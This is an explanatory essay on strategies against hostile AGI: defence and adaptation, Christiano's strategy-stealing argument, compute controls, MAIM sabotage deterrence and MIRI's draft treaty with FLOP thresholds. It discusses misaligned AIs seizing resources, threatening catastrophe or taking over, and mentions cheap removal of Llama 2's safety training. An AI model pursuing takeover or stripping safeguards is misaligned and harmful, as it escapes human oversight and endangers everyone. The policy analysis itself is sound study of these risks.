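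Most of these defences work without anyone first finding the attacker. Buterin calls this approach "armor the sheep". He thinks the alternative, hunting down all the wolves, would require a dominant power that watches everybody. If that power's own AI were misaligned, nobody else would have the means to resist it. He therefore wants AI capabilities to spread widely enough to maintain a balance of power. Buterin, Dew and Pande's May 2026 interview, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, discusses a related idea, "sanctuary technology", which provides safety without taking away people's freedom.

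Buterin still wants to slow superintelligence down, and thinks the least intrusive reliable way is probably a treaty on the most advanced hardware. He worries most about actors close to the military, who will push to be exempt. His case for defence depends on the second-strongest AI being close behind the strongest, and on somebody installing the filters and sensors before an attack.

### Toner and the time to adapt

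In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner accepts that advanced AI could help terrorists carry out catastrophic attacks, that some will try, and that society is not ready. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must indefinitely keep such AI from spreading.

Her reason is that any fixed level of capability gets cheaper over time. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone who owned a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Attempts to restrict access to a fixed AI capability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective.

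Toner calls the time between the first appearance of a capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it, for example by helping power companies rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA or stockpiling protective equipment. Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for a while, and better forecasts let preparations start earlier. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) similarly argues that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that society should also reduce the harm a given capability does once it has spread.

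In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimate that the most advanced AI is at most a few months ahead of what is publicly available. They conclude that governments should invest in resilience now, but concede that this takes money, legislation and cooperation between agencies, and that the US federal government is not known for being good at these. If the gap is that short, governments have to do most of the work before anyone has seen the capability it is meant to guard against.

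Toner's argument suggests that keeping AGI from spreading will get harder every year. It gives less support to the hope that defenders will cope, because she limits her argument to misuse. People have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves, and Toner is much less hopeful that adaptation would work there. She also discusses the suggestion that the newest AI could defend against all less advanced ones, for example by designing vaccines against viruses engineered with an older model, and thinks this will work to some extent in some cases. It is probably the best hope for the owners of the first AGI, provided they stay ahead and people adopt the new defences quickly.

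Aligned AI could also reduce the number of dangerous systems. Barten and Martin cite the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's March 2025 essay "AI for AI safety" as an earlier, more general discussion of how AI might help defenders. Their own suggestions include using AI to check other systems for hidden goals, to watch for unusual behaviour across many deployed systems, and to spread the best safety measures to laboratories that have fallen behind. Spreading safety measures would help with careless developers, but not with anyone who wants a dangerous AGI.

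### The strategy-stealing assumption

Even if the aligned side starts with most of the world's resources, it could lose them over time. Paul Christiano's essay *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives an argument, which he credits to Jessica Taylor, for thinking it would not.

1. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 per cent.
2. Divide the humans into 99 groups, each with as much as the unaligned AI.
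3. Assume that whatever the AI does to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of the same size can do something similar and gain about as much. This is the strategy-stealing assumption.
4. Then none of the hundred has an advantage over the others, and each can expect to end up with about the same influence. Humans keep about 99 per cent.

"Stealing" here means copying. If the unaligned AI finds a profitable investment, an aligned AI can make a similar one and pay the proceeds to its owner. Humans also need aligned AI for step 3, because without it they could not match the unaligned AI's thinking. People do not yet know what they want in the long run, so the influence has to be flexible enough for them to decide later how to use it.

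For example, say that an established coalition has 99 units of resources and a newcomer has 1. If both grow by 10 per cent a year, they have about 257 and 2.6 units after ten years, and the ratio is still 99 to 1. If the coalition grows at a rate g and the newcomer at a rate h, the ratio after t years is

99 × ((1 + g) / (1 + h))ᵗ

When g and h are equal, the ratio never changes. If the newcomer grows by 20 per cent a year and the coalition by 10, the newcomer catches up in about 53 years. If the newcomer doubles every year instead, it catches up in less than eight. So the coalition can stay ahead for a while if it grows a little more slowly than the newcomer, but not for long if it grows much more slowly.

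One commenter agreed that humans who had solved alignment, held 99 per cent of resources and did not fight among themselves would probably keep their share, but wondered how they would get into that position. If alignment fails, unaligned AIs will probably have most of the resources. The commenter's best guess was that progress would be gradual, with many AIs, and that somebody would build an unaligned AI, by accident or on purpose, after people had mostly solved alignment.

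### Where copying fails

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is a failure to align powerful AI at all, since only people whose goals happened to match the AI's could then use it. Values may also drift from one generation to the next, and institutions may come to pursue their own aims, but he worries less about these. Some values may be easier to persuade people of than others, so a newcomer with a simple ideology could win followers in a way that people with subtler values can't copy.

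Christiano also considers whether unaligned AIs might cooperate better than humans because their goals are easier to state and trade off. He thinks humans could cooperate well enough by dividing gains fairly, voting or holding lotteries. Civilisations like ours may exist in simulations, but he doesn't think this clearly breaks the assumption. Humans also care about more than long-run influence. Suppose the coalition starts with 99 units of resources and the newcomer with 1. If the newcomer devotes everything to gaining influence and the coalition devotes only a tenth, then 9.9 units compete with 1, and the newcomer can expect about 9 per cent of the influence instead of 1. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss, which the majority might reduce by taxing savers.

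The other four items bear on violence and threats:

- **Human fragility.** An AI that does not care about living things can threaten to release a plague or wreck an ecosystem, while an aligned AI has to keep its people alive. The machines depend on complicated infrastructure, so the weakness may be on their side instead.
- **Persuasion.** If an AI does whatever a certain person wants, an enemy can defeat it by changing that person's mind. People could protect themselves by talking to almost nobody, but few would accept that.
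- **Bargaining.** A minority with 1 per cent might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority can't profit from the same threat.
- **Recklessness.** Actors who don't mind the world's destruction can use dangerous technologies that others avoid.

Christiano has no firm view on how serious the bargaining problem is. He thinks recklessness probably isn't a big problem, because causing extinction on purpose looks much easier than causing it by accident, though he says he could easily be wrong. This argument offers little reassurance about a newcomer causing extinction on purpose.

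The example with 99 units and 1 unit leaves all this out, because it assumes that each side's resources change only through its own growth and that neither side can destroy what the other has. Suppose instead that the newcomer can spend half a unit on an attack that destroys 98.5 of the coalition's units. Each side then has half a unit, and the newcomer's share has risen from 1 per cent to 50. To match the coalition's 99 units by growth alone, the newcomer would have needed another 98.

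The coalition may have the same weapon, but using it first could only raise its share from 99 per cent to 100, and using it afterwards would not recover what it had lost. Any of the 99 human groups could also launch the same attack, but most of the victims would be other humans. Humanity can therefore copy the newcomer's strategy but would gain less from it, so the argument fails at step 3. Christiano thinks people's decisions affect the long run mostly by changing how much weight different preferences get, but he allows for this case by making an exception for decisions that cause extinction.

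He concludes overall that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to act on. He adds that a large majority does not have to copy a minority's harmful strategy, because it can stop the minority from carrying it out. This makes the coalition look stronger, but the coalition must then notice the attack in time and be able and willing to intervene.

Wei Dai, whom Christiano credits with two of the items on his list, also objected that an AI that respects its owner's wishes will respect the owner's mistakes, which an unaligned AI can exploit. Christiano answered that owners need not give narrow orders and could instead tell the AI to gain flexible influence for them and make sure they stay in control of it. That would make the AI more competitive, but owners would have to trust it with far more than a narrow task. Wei Dai also argued that if people can't make the assumption true,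 they would do better to seek an advantage large enough to prevent unaligned AIs from arising (a pivotal act) or to get the world's governments to coordinate (an international agreement).

### Why the distribution of chips matters

Chips are probably the easiest part of the aligned side's advantage to measure. Suppose the aligned side has 990,000 chips, the newcomer has 10,000 of the same kind, and each running copy of an AGI needs ten. The aligned side can run 99,000 copies and the newcomer 1,000. The extra copies can look for software flaws, design vaccines or earn money to buy more chips. If the newcomer finds methods that get ten times as much out of each chip, its effective share of compute rises from 1 per cent to about 9. The aligned side still has a large lead, but a second tenfold gain would remove it.

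On this view, who holds the chips matters more than a ban on building AGI. But the aligned side's lead is smaller in practice if most of its chips are busy with other work. If it has about 100 times as many chips as a newcomer but uses only 2 per cent of them for defence, while the newcomer uses all of its own for attack, its advantage is only about 2 to 1. Some defences, such as the air filters Buterin wants in buildings, also depend on things other than computation.

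Buterin would add that no single actor should get very far ahead, because he thinks defence then becomes unrealistic. A company with an aligned AGI and 99 per cent of the world's chips would have enough compute for the strategy-stealing argument to apply, but if its AGI later went wrong, nobody could oppose it. Several actors with aligned AGIs who could check one another would be safer in that respect, as long as they cooperated against a hostile newcomer.

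Limits on chip sales could help preserve such a distribution without banning AGI. Toner says export controls are useless against someone who puts eight chips in a basement, but could realistically reduce the number of actors able to build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay treats export controls as a modest measure, but warns that if nonproliferation is the main defence, one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could undo that defence.

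Barten and Martin discuss a broader version of the idea, in which aligned AIs occupy the profitable parts of the economy first and leave few resources for a hostile AI. They doubt this would be enough, because law-abiding AIs would leave theft and other crime open to the hostile one, and a takeover might not need many resources.

### What the law allows a defender to do

Barten and Martin also object that the law would constrain an aligned AGI more than a hostile one. An intent-aligned AGI acts for people or organisations who are liable for what it does, so in practice it has to obey the law. A hostile AGI can spread to any server it can hack, hire people with stolen money and manipulate others into helping it. This is also a problem for strategy-stealing, because the aligned side cannot lawfully copy those strategies.

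The defender's legal powers would depend on whom it worked for. A private security company could use an AGI to protect its clients' systems, but might have few legal ways to act outside those systems. Police have wider powers, but they generally have to wait until someone breaks the law and can act only on their own state's territory. An AI police force could not stop a hostile AGI that gained power through lawful persuasion or by working entirely from abroad.

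An army can act abroad, but it has to follow the law of war and normally can't act against its own country's citizens or their AIs. If it destroyed a foreign data centre to stop a hostile AGI, the host country might treat the strike as an act of war. A security service could try the same in secret, perhaps outside local law, but if discovered, it could cause the same escalation. Barten and Martin's last case is an AI that takes over the functions of a state or closely advises its leader. It could do anything the constitution allows, but it might need a democratic mandate of its own, and a flaw in its alignment would be far more dangerous.

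Defenders' options depend heavily on whether the hostile AGI's owner agrees to have it stopped. A company that has lost control of its system will often welcome help. Other owners may not believe their AGI is a threat, or may want it to take over because they think it would run the world better. If the owner refuses, defenders would probably need police powers and evidence of a crime, and the rules would differ from country to country.

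Governments could pass laws giving defensive AIs more freedom to act. Barten and Martin warn that such laws might themselves threaten citizens, and would be hard to pass unless the public understood the danger. If an AGI ignored the law instead, the backlash would grow with the AGI's power, and in an extreme case it might have to take over the world to keep operating. They also note that a government with enough political support can already block a dangerous project before deployment, without help from AI. Without that support, nobody can lawfully block the project, even with an aligned AGI.

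There is a good reply, and Barten and Martin give part of it themselves. Lawful defenders can have money, staff, public credibility and the authorities' cooperation. They can buy chips openly, ask data-centre owners to disconnect a suspect customer and warn everyone at once about a newly discovered flaw. A hostile AGI that breaks the law has to hide from all these people, and each crime gives the police a reason to act. Companies could also hand their aligned AGIs to a government, which would have more legal room to use them. These advantages matter most against an AGI that needs time to gather resources, and much less against one that stays within the law until it is ready to strike.

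Barten and Martin conclude that the balance between attack and defence remains uncertain, and they worry that a hostile AGI might need to win in only one field to defeat all the defences. Herd, in a comment on their post, was more pessimistic about the long run. He thinks such defences could work against AGI but not against a superintelligence that invents and plans at a truly superhuman level. They might improve safety for months or years, which he thinks could be crucial.

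## The view that access to compute must be restricted

Training another AGI with present methods takes a great many chips, so whoever controls the chips can stop a project before there is a hostile system to fight. Some supporters of restricting chips would allow only a few powerful states to have advanced AI, while others want nobody to build anything more advanced until it is safe.

### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

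Building an AI system takes compute, data, algorithms and skilled people, and a government that wanted to stop an AGI project could in principle target any of these. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is an especially good target. The nineteen contributors, several of them at OpenAI, disagree about which controls would be wise, but the paper describes four properties of compute that make controls feasible.

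A large AI cluster is hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon announced would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking. The buildings can cover several football fields, and their owners need permits and a very large power connection. A government could still hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial site, and satellite pictures of a data centre don't show what its chips are calculating.

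Owners can also withhold chips, because two people can't use the same computing time and whoever has the machine can disconnect everyone else. Ideas and weights are harder to withhold, because anybody who has a copy can easily make more. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. A hacker who breaks into a data centre loses the stolen computing time once the owner notices, but keeps any model weights they have copied.

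Computing power is also easy to measure, since inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, whereas nobody can measure a research team's talent this way. Very few firms make the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. AI data-centre chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022, so rules about them would leave almost every computer unaffected.

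Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs, and the finished model, on each property:

| | Easy to detect | Easy to withhold | Easy to count | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These ratings are judgements. The last row shows why timing matters. Few companies can train a frontier model, but running a single copy may take only a few dozen chips, and nobody can reliably find every computer running one. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules about how people use AI cannot prevent the worst harms by themselves. Governments also have to control development, when a project still needs thousands of chips.

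Chip controls therefore work best against a rival developer who trains an AGI from scratch, and much less well against somebody who has stolen an AGI's weights. They also miss small specialised models such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took.

### A few states keep advanced AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that the great powers treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They want to deter rival powers from trying to dominate the world with AI, and to keep the means of building dangerous AI away from terrorists and small pariah states.

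They call the deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It relies on the following argument:

1. If one state builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it, that state could dominate all the others. If it loses control, the AI endangers everyone.
2. Rival states therefore have a reason to disable the project before it finishes, whether or not they expect the AI to be aligned.
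3. They have the means to do so, because large AI projects are fairly easy to spy on and sabotage.
4. Knowing this, no state makes the attempt.

Step 2 gives reason to doubt that the first aligned AGI will prevent others from being built. A rival government has good reason to fear a superintelligence that obeys someone else, so alignment would not protect the project from attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter a rush into fully automated AI research, which they call an intelligence recursion. Suppose a developer has an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if this sped up AI research only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year. They think a state that pursued this at full speed would very probably lose control.

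A rival would begin with spying, then move to hidden sabotage, such as making chips fail more often or spoiling a training run. If that didn't work, it could openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then bomb data centres, and finally threaten things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think the builder could do little about this. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, could raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

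Terrorists are less predictable than governments, so Hendrycks and colleagues would keep advanced chips and model weights away from them instead of relying on threats. Sellers of advanced chips would need licences that name the recipient, and officials would check that the chips stayed where they were supposed to be. Companies would protect model weights well enough to stop a well-funded terrorist group, but not the best spies of a great power. Keeping those spies out could take years and drive away foreign researchers, and Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies.

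In effect, they accept that the United States and China will both have advanced AI. They worry more that somebody will publish the weights of a model with expert knowledge of viruses, because nobody can take back a published model. They argue that keeping such models from terrorists gives governments time to prepare, though they don't claim it will work forever. This is close to Toner's idea of an adaptation buffer.

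Hendrycks and colleagues also intend the standoff between the great powers to be temporary. Once AI has made states richer and relations have improved, they imagine the powers supervising a slow intelligence recursion together and sharing the benefits. They would like the accepted risk to stay near three in a million, the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set for the chance that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere.

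### Whether the threat of sabotage would hold

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak because MAIM requires a state to attack first. A nuclear power can wait for an attack and then retaliate, because some of its weapons would survive. Under MAIM, a state has to act on uncertain evidence, before its rival's AI becomes too strong to stop. If it strikes too early, it may start a war over an ordinary commercial project.

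In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford similarly objected that governments may not be able to tell how close a rival is to superintelligence, or be confident that sabotage would stop it.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect spying to be easy, since a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would give spies access to most AI companies. They also propose inspections, perhaps by AI systems that examine a company's code and report only whether it follows the rules, so that no secrets leak. But the inspectors would still need to know what to look for. AI already assists with AI research, and full automation might come so gradually that there is no clear moment to strike.

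Sabotage might also only delay a project. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to Stuxnet, but that worm seems to have left most of Iran's centrifuges intact. A rival could attack repeatedly or threaten the builder's other interests. The threat would work if the builder expected to lose more than it gained, but it would work less well if the builder stood to gain permanent control of the world.

MAIM is also easiest to carry out while AGI needs enormous data centres. If a few hundred chips were enough, a rival couldn't find all the projects or attack them all.

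The greatest danger is that an attack on a data centre leads to war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing an incentive that states already have, not advocating attacks. They would reduce the risk of war by having each side make clear in advance how it would escalate, and by putting data centres far from cities. Governments would also agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. These measures are sensible, but two governments that could agree on all of them would already be close to agreeing on a treaty.

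Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless reject a voluntary halt to AI development. They argue that militaries want the capabilities it would forbid, and that states would break any treaty that lacked verification and the threat of force. Supporters of a worldwide ban can accept both points and include inspections and enforcement in the treaty.

### A treaty under which nobody builds it

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, takes this approach. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its governing council. The coalition would find the world's existing AI chips, track new ones, and apply rules that depend on the total size of a training run:

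| Size of training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to 18 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 18 days to 5 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than 5 years |

Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or other chips with the same total performance, in one place. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The last column of the table shows what somebody could do with them in secret. Each has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP per second, so at 40 per cent of peak the 16 chips together manage

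16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

At that speed, a run of 10²² FLOP takes about 18 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or about five years. Less precise arithmetic, which many developers now use in training, could roughly halve both times.

Developers could evade the limit by training one model across many small clusters. A hundred hidden clusters of 16 chips would cost about $50 million and could in theory perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days, but slow connections between the sites would waste much of the chips' time. Sastry and colleagues considered this kind of training infeasible in 2024, though they knew of no fundamental reason it would remain so.

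The banned range begins well below the frontier. Sastry and colleagues use an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which is twenty times the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. By their figures, renting the chips for such a run would cost about $100 million. At the same prices, a run at the limit would cost about $5 million, which many companies could afford. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models from 2025 with public weights, took about four and five times the limit, respectively. MIRI chose a low limit because nobody knows what size of run would produce a dangerous system, and because algorithms improve every year, so a run of the same size can produce a more capable system.

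Monitored data centres would keep their chips so that people could go on using existing models. This is a compromise, because a government that expelled the inspectors might do a lot of training before anyone stopped it. With 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent of peak, it would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days and 10²⁵ in a month. MIRI accepts that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, but it prefers to keep them and rely on inspection and firm enforcement.

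Limits on chips are not enough by themselves, because researchers keep finding ways to do the same work with fewer of them. MIRI cites an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Inspectors would interview researchers, hear from whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, which makes it easier to monitor. The plan fails without this ban, but the ban is probably its weakest part, because algorithms are much harder to detect and withhold than chips.

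The halt would also have to cover every country. MIRI's draft agreement estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates cover only the time to reach the present frontier, and nobody knows how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence. The version MIRI presented at a 2026 conference, also called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, repeats both estimates.

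Countries outside the coalition would get no advanced chips. If one of them tried to build a superintelligence anyway, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then act to disrupt the project. MIRI modelled parts of the draft on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. The world has survived that, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, it could not survive even one country building it.

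MIRI would lift the restrictions only after researchers had spent years successfully solving alignment problems and agreed that their methods worked. It would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, cautious AI project under worldwide supervision. It opposes waiting to see how dangerous AI becomes, partly because nobody can predict when a dangerous capability will appear, and partly because chips would spread further in the meantime.

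The plan is much harder to carry out if an AGI already exists. MIRI warns that once somebody has trained a system that can cause a catastrophe when it runs, or can do much of the work of AI research, governments must control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. That requires more invasive inspection. Without controls on use, an aligned AGI's owners could obey the limits on training while the AGI looked for methods that needed fewer chips. The research ban would forbid this, but inspectors would need some way to distinguish it from the AGI's other work.

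Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes looser limits in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and the speed at which anyone runs a system at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s. His main concern is systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once, and he would make their developers strictly liable for the harm they do. Unlike a cap on training, a cap on running speed limits what an owner can get out of a finished AGI. But 10²⁷ FLOP is enough to train GPT-4 fifty times, so Aguirre's plan leaves a smaller safety margin than MIRI's if algorithms keep improving.

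### Hooker's case against compute thresholds

Some laws already use training compute to decide which models need more scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act, for example, has a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The computer scientist Sara Hooker opposes such rules in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is very uncertain and changes quickly. In a passage quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), she calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

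*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes several ways to get a more capable or more dangerous model without a large training run. Developers can use more compute when the model is answering, for instance by having it write many answers and choosing the best. They can train a small model to imitate a large one, a method called distillation. They can also fine-tune an existing model, typically with less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train the original. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and a budget of $200.

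All these methods start from an already-trained model, so they matter more once an AGI exists. One per cent of gpt-oss-120B's training compute, for example, is about 5 × 10²² FLOP, and a run of that size would need approval under MIRI's draft. A run a tenth as large would need no approval, and 16 H100s could finish it in nine days. If somebody leaked an AGI's weights, a small group might change its goals without coming near the banned range.

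A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 above 10²⁶. Regulators might then spend much of their time on models that nobody considers unusual any more.

Defenders of thresholds mostly admit these faults and make more modest claims. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes thresholds as a simple but imprecise way to pick out models that may be dangerous. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler say regulators should use them as one tool among many, alongside tests of what a model can do. They are also hopeful about "effective compute", a measure that takes account of better algorithms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says thresholds are often imperfect but necessary, and that governments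 should be ready to change the numbers or replace the measure.

These are good replies for a threshold used only to choose which models get a closer look. If it flags a harmless model, the developer has some extra paperwork, and later tests can correct the mistake. MIRI instead uses a threshold to decide what people may build at all. Because MIRI is willing to ban many harmless runs, the threshold doesn't have to measure risk accurately, but it does have to keep dangerous systems out of reach for anyone who stays below it. That seems plausible for people who start from scratch with today's methods, but not for people who start with a copy of an AGI.

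### Lost benefits and concentrated power

MIRI concedes in its draft agreement that a halt would mean giving up useful AI, end America's lead in the field and impose costs on industry and financial markets. People could keep using existing models, and developers could keep building specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But more general systems might greatly benefit medicine and science, and the halt could delay them for decades. MIRI thinks the halt is worth these losses because it considers even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable.

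This argument, like Yudkowsky and Soares's case for a ban, would be weaker if somebody had already aligned an AGI. The case for restricting compute would then depend more on the risks of careless builders, misuse and war. Those risks are stronger reasons to keep chips away from certain people, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, than to stop everyone.

Another option is to keep the technology and invest in defences such as Buterin's. MIRI expects that at least some new weapons will be cheap to use and too hard to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, they may be too slow. For example, they might eventually secure all critical software, but AI will probably be able to break into some systems before anyone has repaired them.

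Restricting chips also gives a lot of power to whoever allocates them. Sastry and colleagues warn that companies could use the state's authority for their own ends, and that governments could use it to suppress dissent. If a regulator could switch off chips remotely, hackers or a misaligned AI might be able to as well. One safeguard they discuss is requiring several parties to approve any very large training run, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. No party could then act alone, but any of them could block useful work.

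Another option is an international laboratory where rival countries would build advanced AI together. Investing in it could leave each country with less for a secret project of its own. But creating it could be one of the largest expansions of international organisations' power in history, and in the worst case an oppressive government might end up in control.

MIRI admits that governments could abuse central control of chips and the tracking of researchers, but thinks the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control an aligned superintelligence built by a private company. This is a strong argument against continuing the race, but it is less useful for comparing a worldwide ban with the plan in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which also tries to prevent any one group from gaining a monopoly.

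Under Hendrycks and colleagues' plan, a few governments would hold most of the power, and everyone else would depend on their goodwill. To spread power within a country, the researchers suggest giving every citizen a key to a share of its compute. Citizens could use their share, lease it out or withhold it, much as workers can withhold their labour. This would do little for people in countries that have no advanced chips.

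Sastry and colleagues would protect privacy and ordinary business by exempting home computers and small clusters from all these rules. This works only while building an AGI takes an industrial quantity of chips. If that quantity keeps falling, governments will eventually have to monitor ordinary computers or let the restrictions lapse. MIRI considers such monitoring morally undesirable and isn't sure it is possible.

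## How much compute a further AGI would need, and how soon others could have it

The compute needed for any given level of ability falls each year as developers improve their algorithms and training data. A simple formula describes the decline:

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

Here C₀ is the compute that trained the first AGI, t is the number of years since then, and g is the yearly efficiency gain. If g is 3, a later builder needs a third of C₀ after one year and a ninth after two.

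Suppose the first AGI took 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, 250 times the estimate for GPT-4 that Sastry and colleagues use. On H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, training would take about 1.6 million chips 90 days. MIRI's draft treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit 5,000 times lower than the compute used in this example. If the compute needed to train an AGI falls by a factor of g each year, it would reach that limit after ln 5,000 / ln g years.

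| Yearly gain g | Compute needed after 3 years | H100s for a 90-day run by then | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60,000 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 7,500 | 4.8 |
| 16 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 400 | 3.1 |
| 60 | 2.3 × 10²² FLOP | 8 | 2.1 |

The last row looks implausible. Nobody has shown that eight chips could ever train an AGI in three months, and the formula has no lower limit. The gains of 16 and 60 come from only about two years of data, so projecting them further ahead makes them less reliable.

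A wrong guess about C₀ changes the dates less than a wrong guess about g. If the first AGI took ten times as much compute, the dates in the last column would be 2.1 years later at g = 3 and about seven months later at g = 60. The guess about C₀ could be off by much more than a factor of ten, though. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), expects AGI to come from a different kind of AI that needs very little compute to train. If he is right, even the first AGI might fall below MIRI's limit.

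Chips get cheaper too, which the formula leaves out. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, or grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. At the rental prices behind the $100 million estimate for GPT-4, the hypothetical run would cost $25 billion. If g is 6 and chips keep getting cheaper at that rate, the same ability would cost about $41 million three years later. Costs have already fallen similarly in image recognition. Training a classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

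### Where the estimates of g come from

The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The figure covers language models from 2012 to 2023, and only their pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Ho later gave its uncertainty range as 1.5 to 64 in an Epoch AI essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

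The figure of 6 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. No single benchmark can track progress for long, because models soon get nearly everything right. So they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability, and then worked out the gain as follows:

1. Within a family of models that share the same methods and data, ability rises with the logarithm of training compute: ability = k × ln(FLOP) + b. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168.
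2. The term b covers whatever compute does not explain, which means better algorithms and data. Among the most capable models it rose by 0.297 a year.
3. A later model therefore reaches the same ability with e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times less compute after one year.

The weak point is k, which is estimated from twelve models. Taken separately, the first two Llama families give gains of 5 and 4, but the third gives 20, and Ho and colleagues don't know why. Their full range is 1 (no progress) to 50. When they followed the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9.

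Aaron Scher's analysis for MIRI, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), used a more direct method. For each level of ability, Scher found the least compute any model had needed to reach it so far, and measured how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was a 16-fold drop per year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most was about 60-fold. He also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with a tenth of the training compute (about 8 × 10²³ FLOP).

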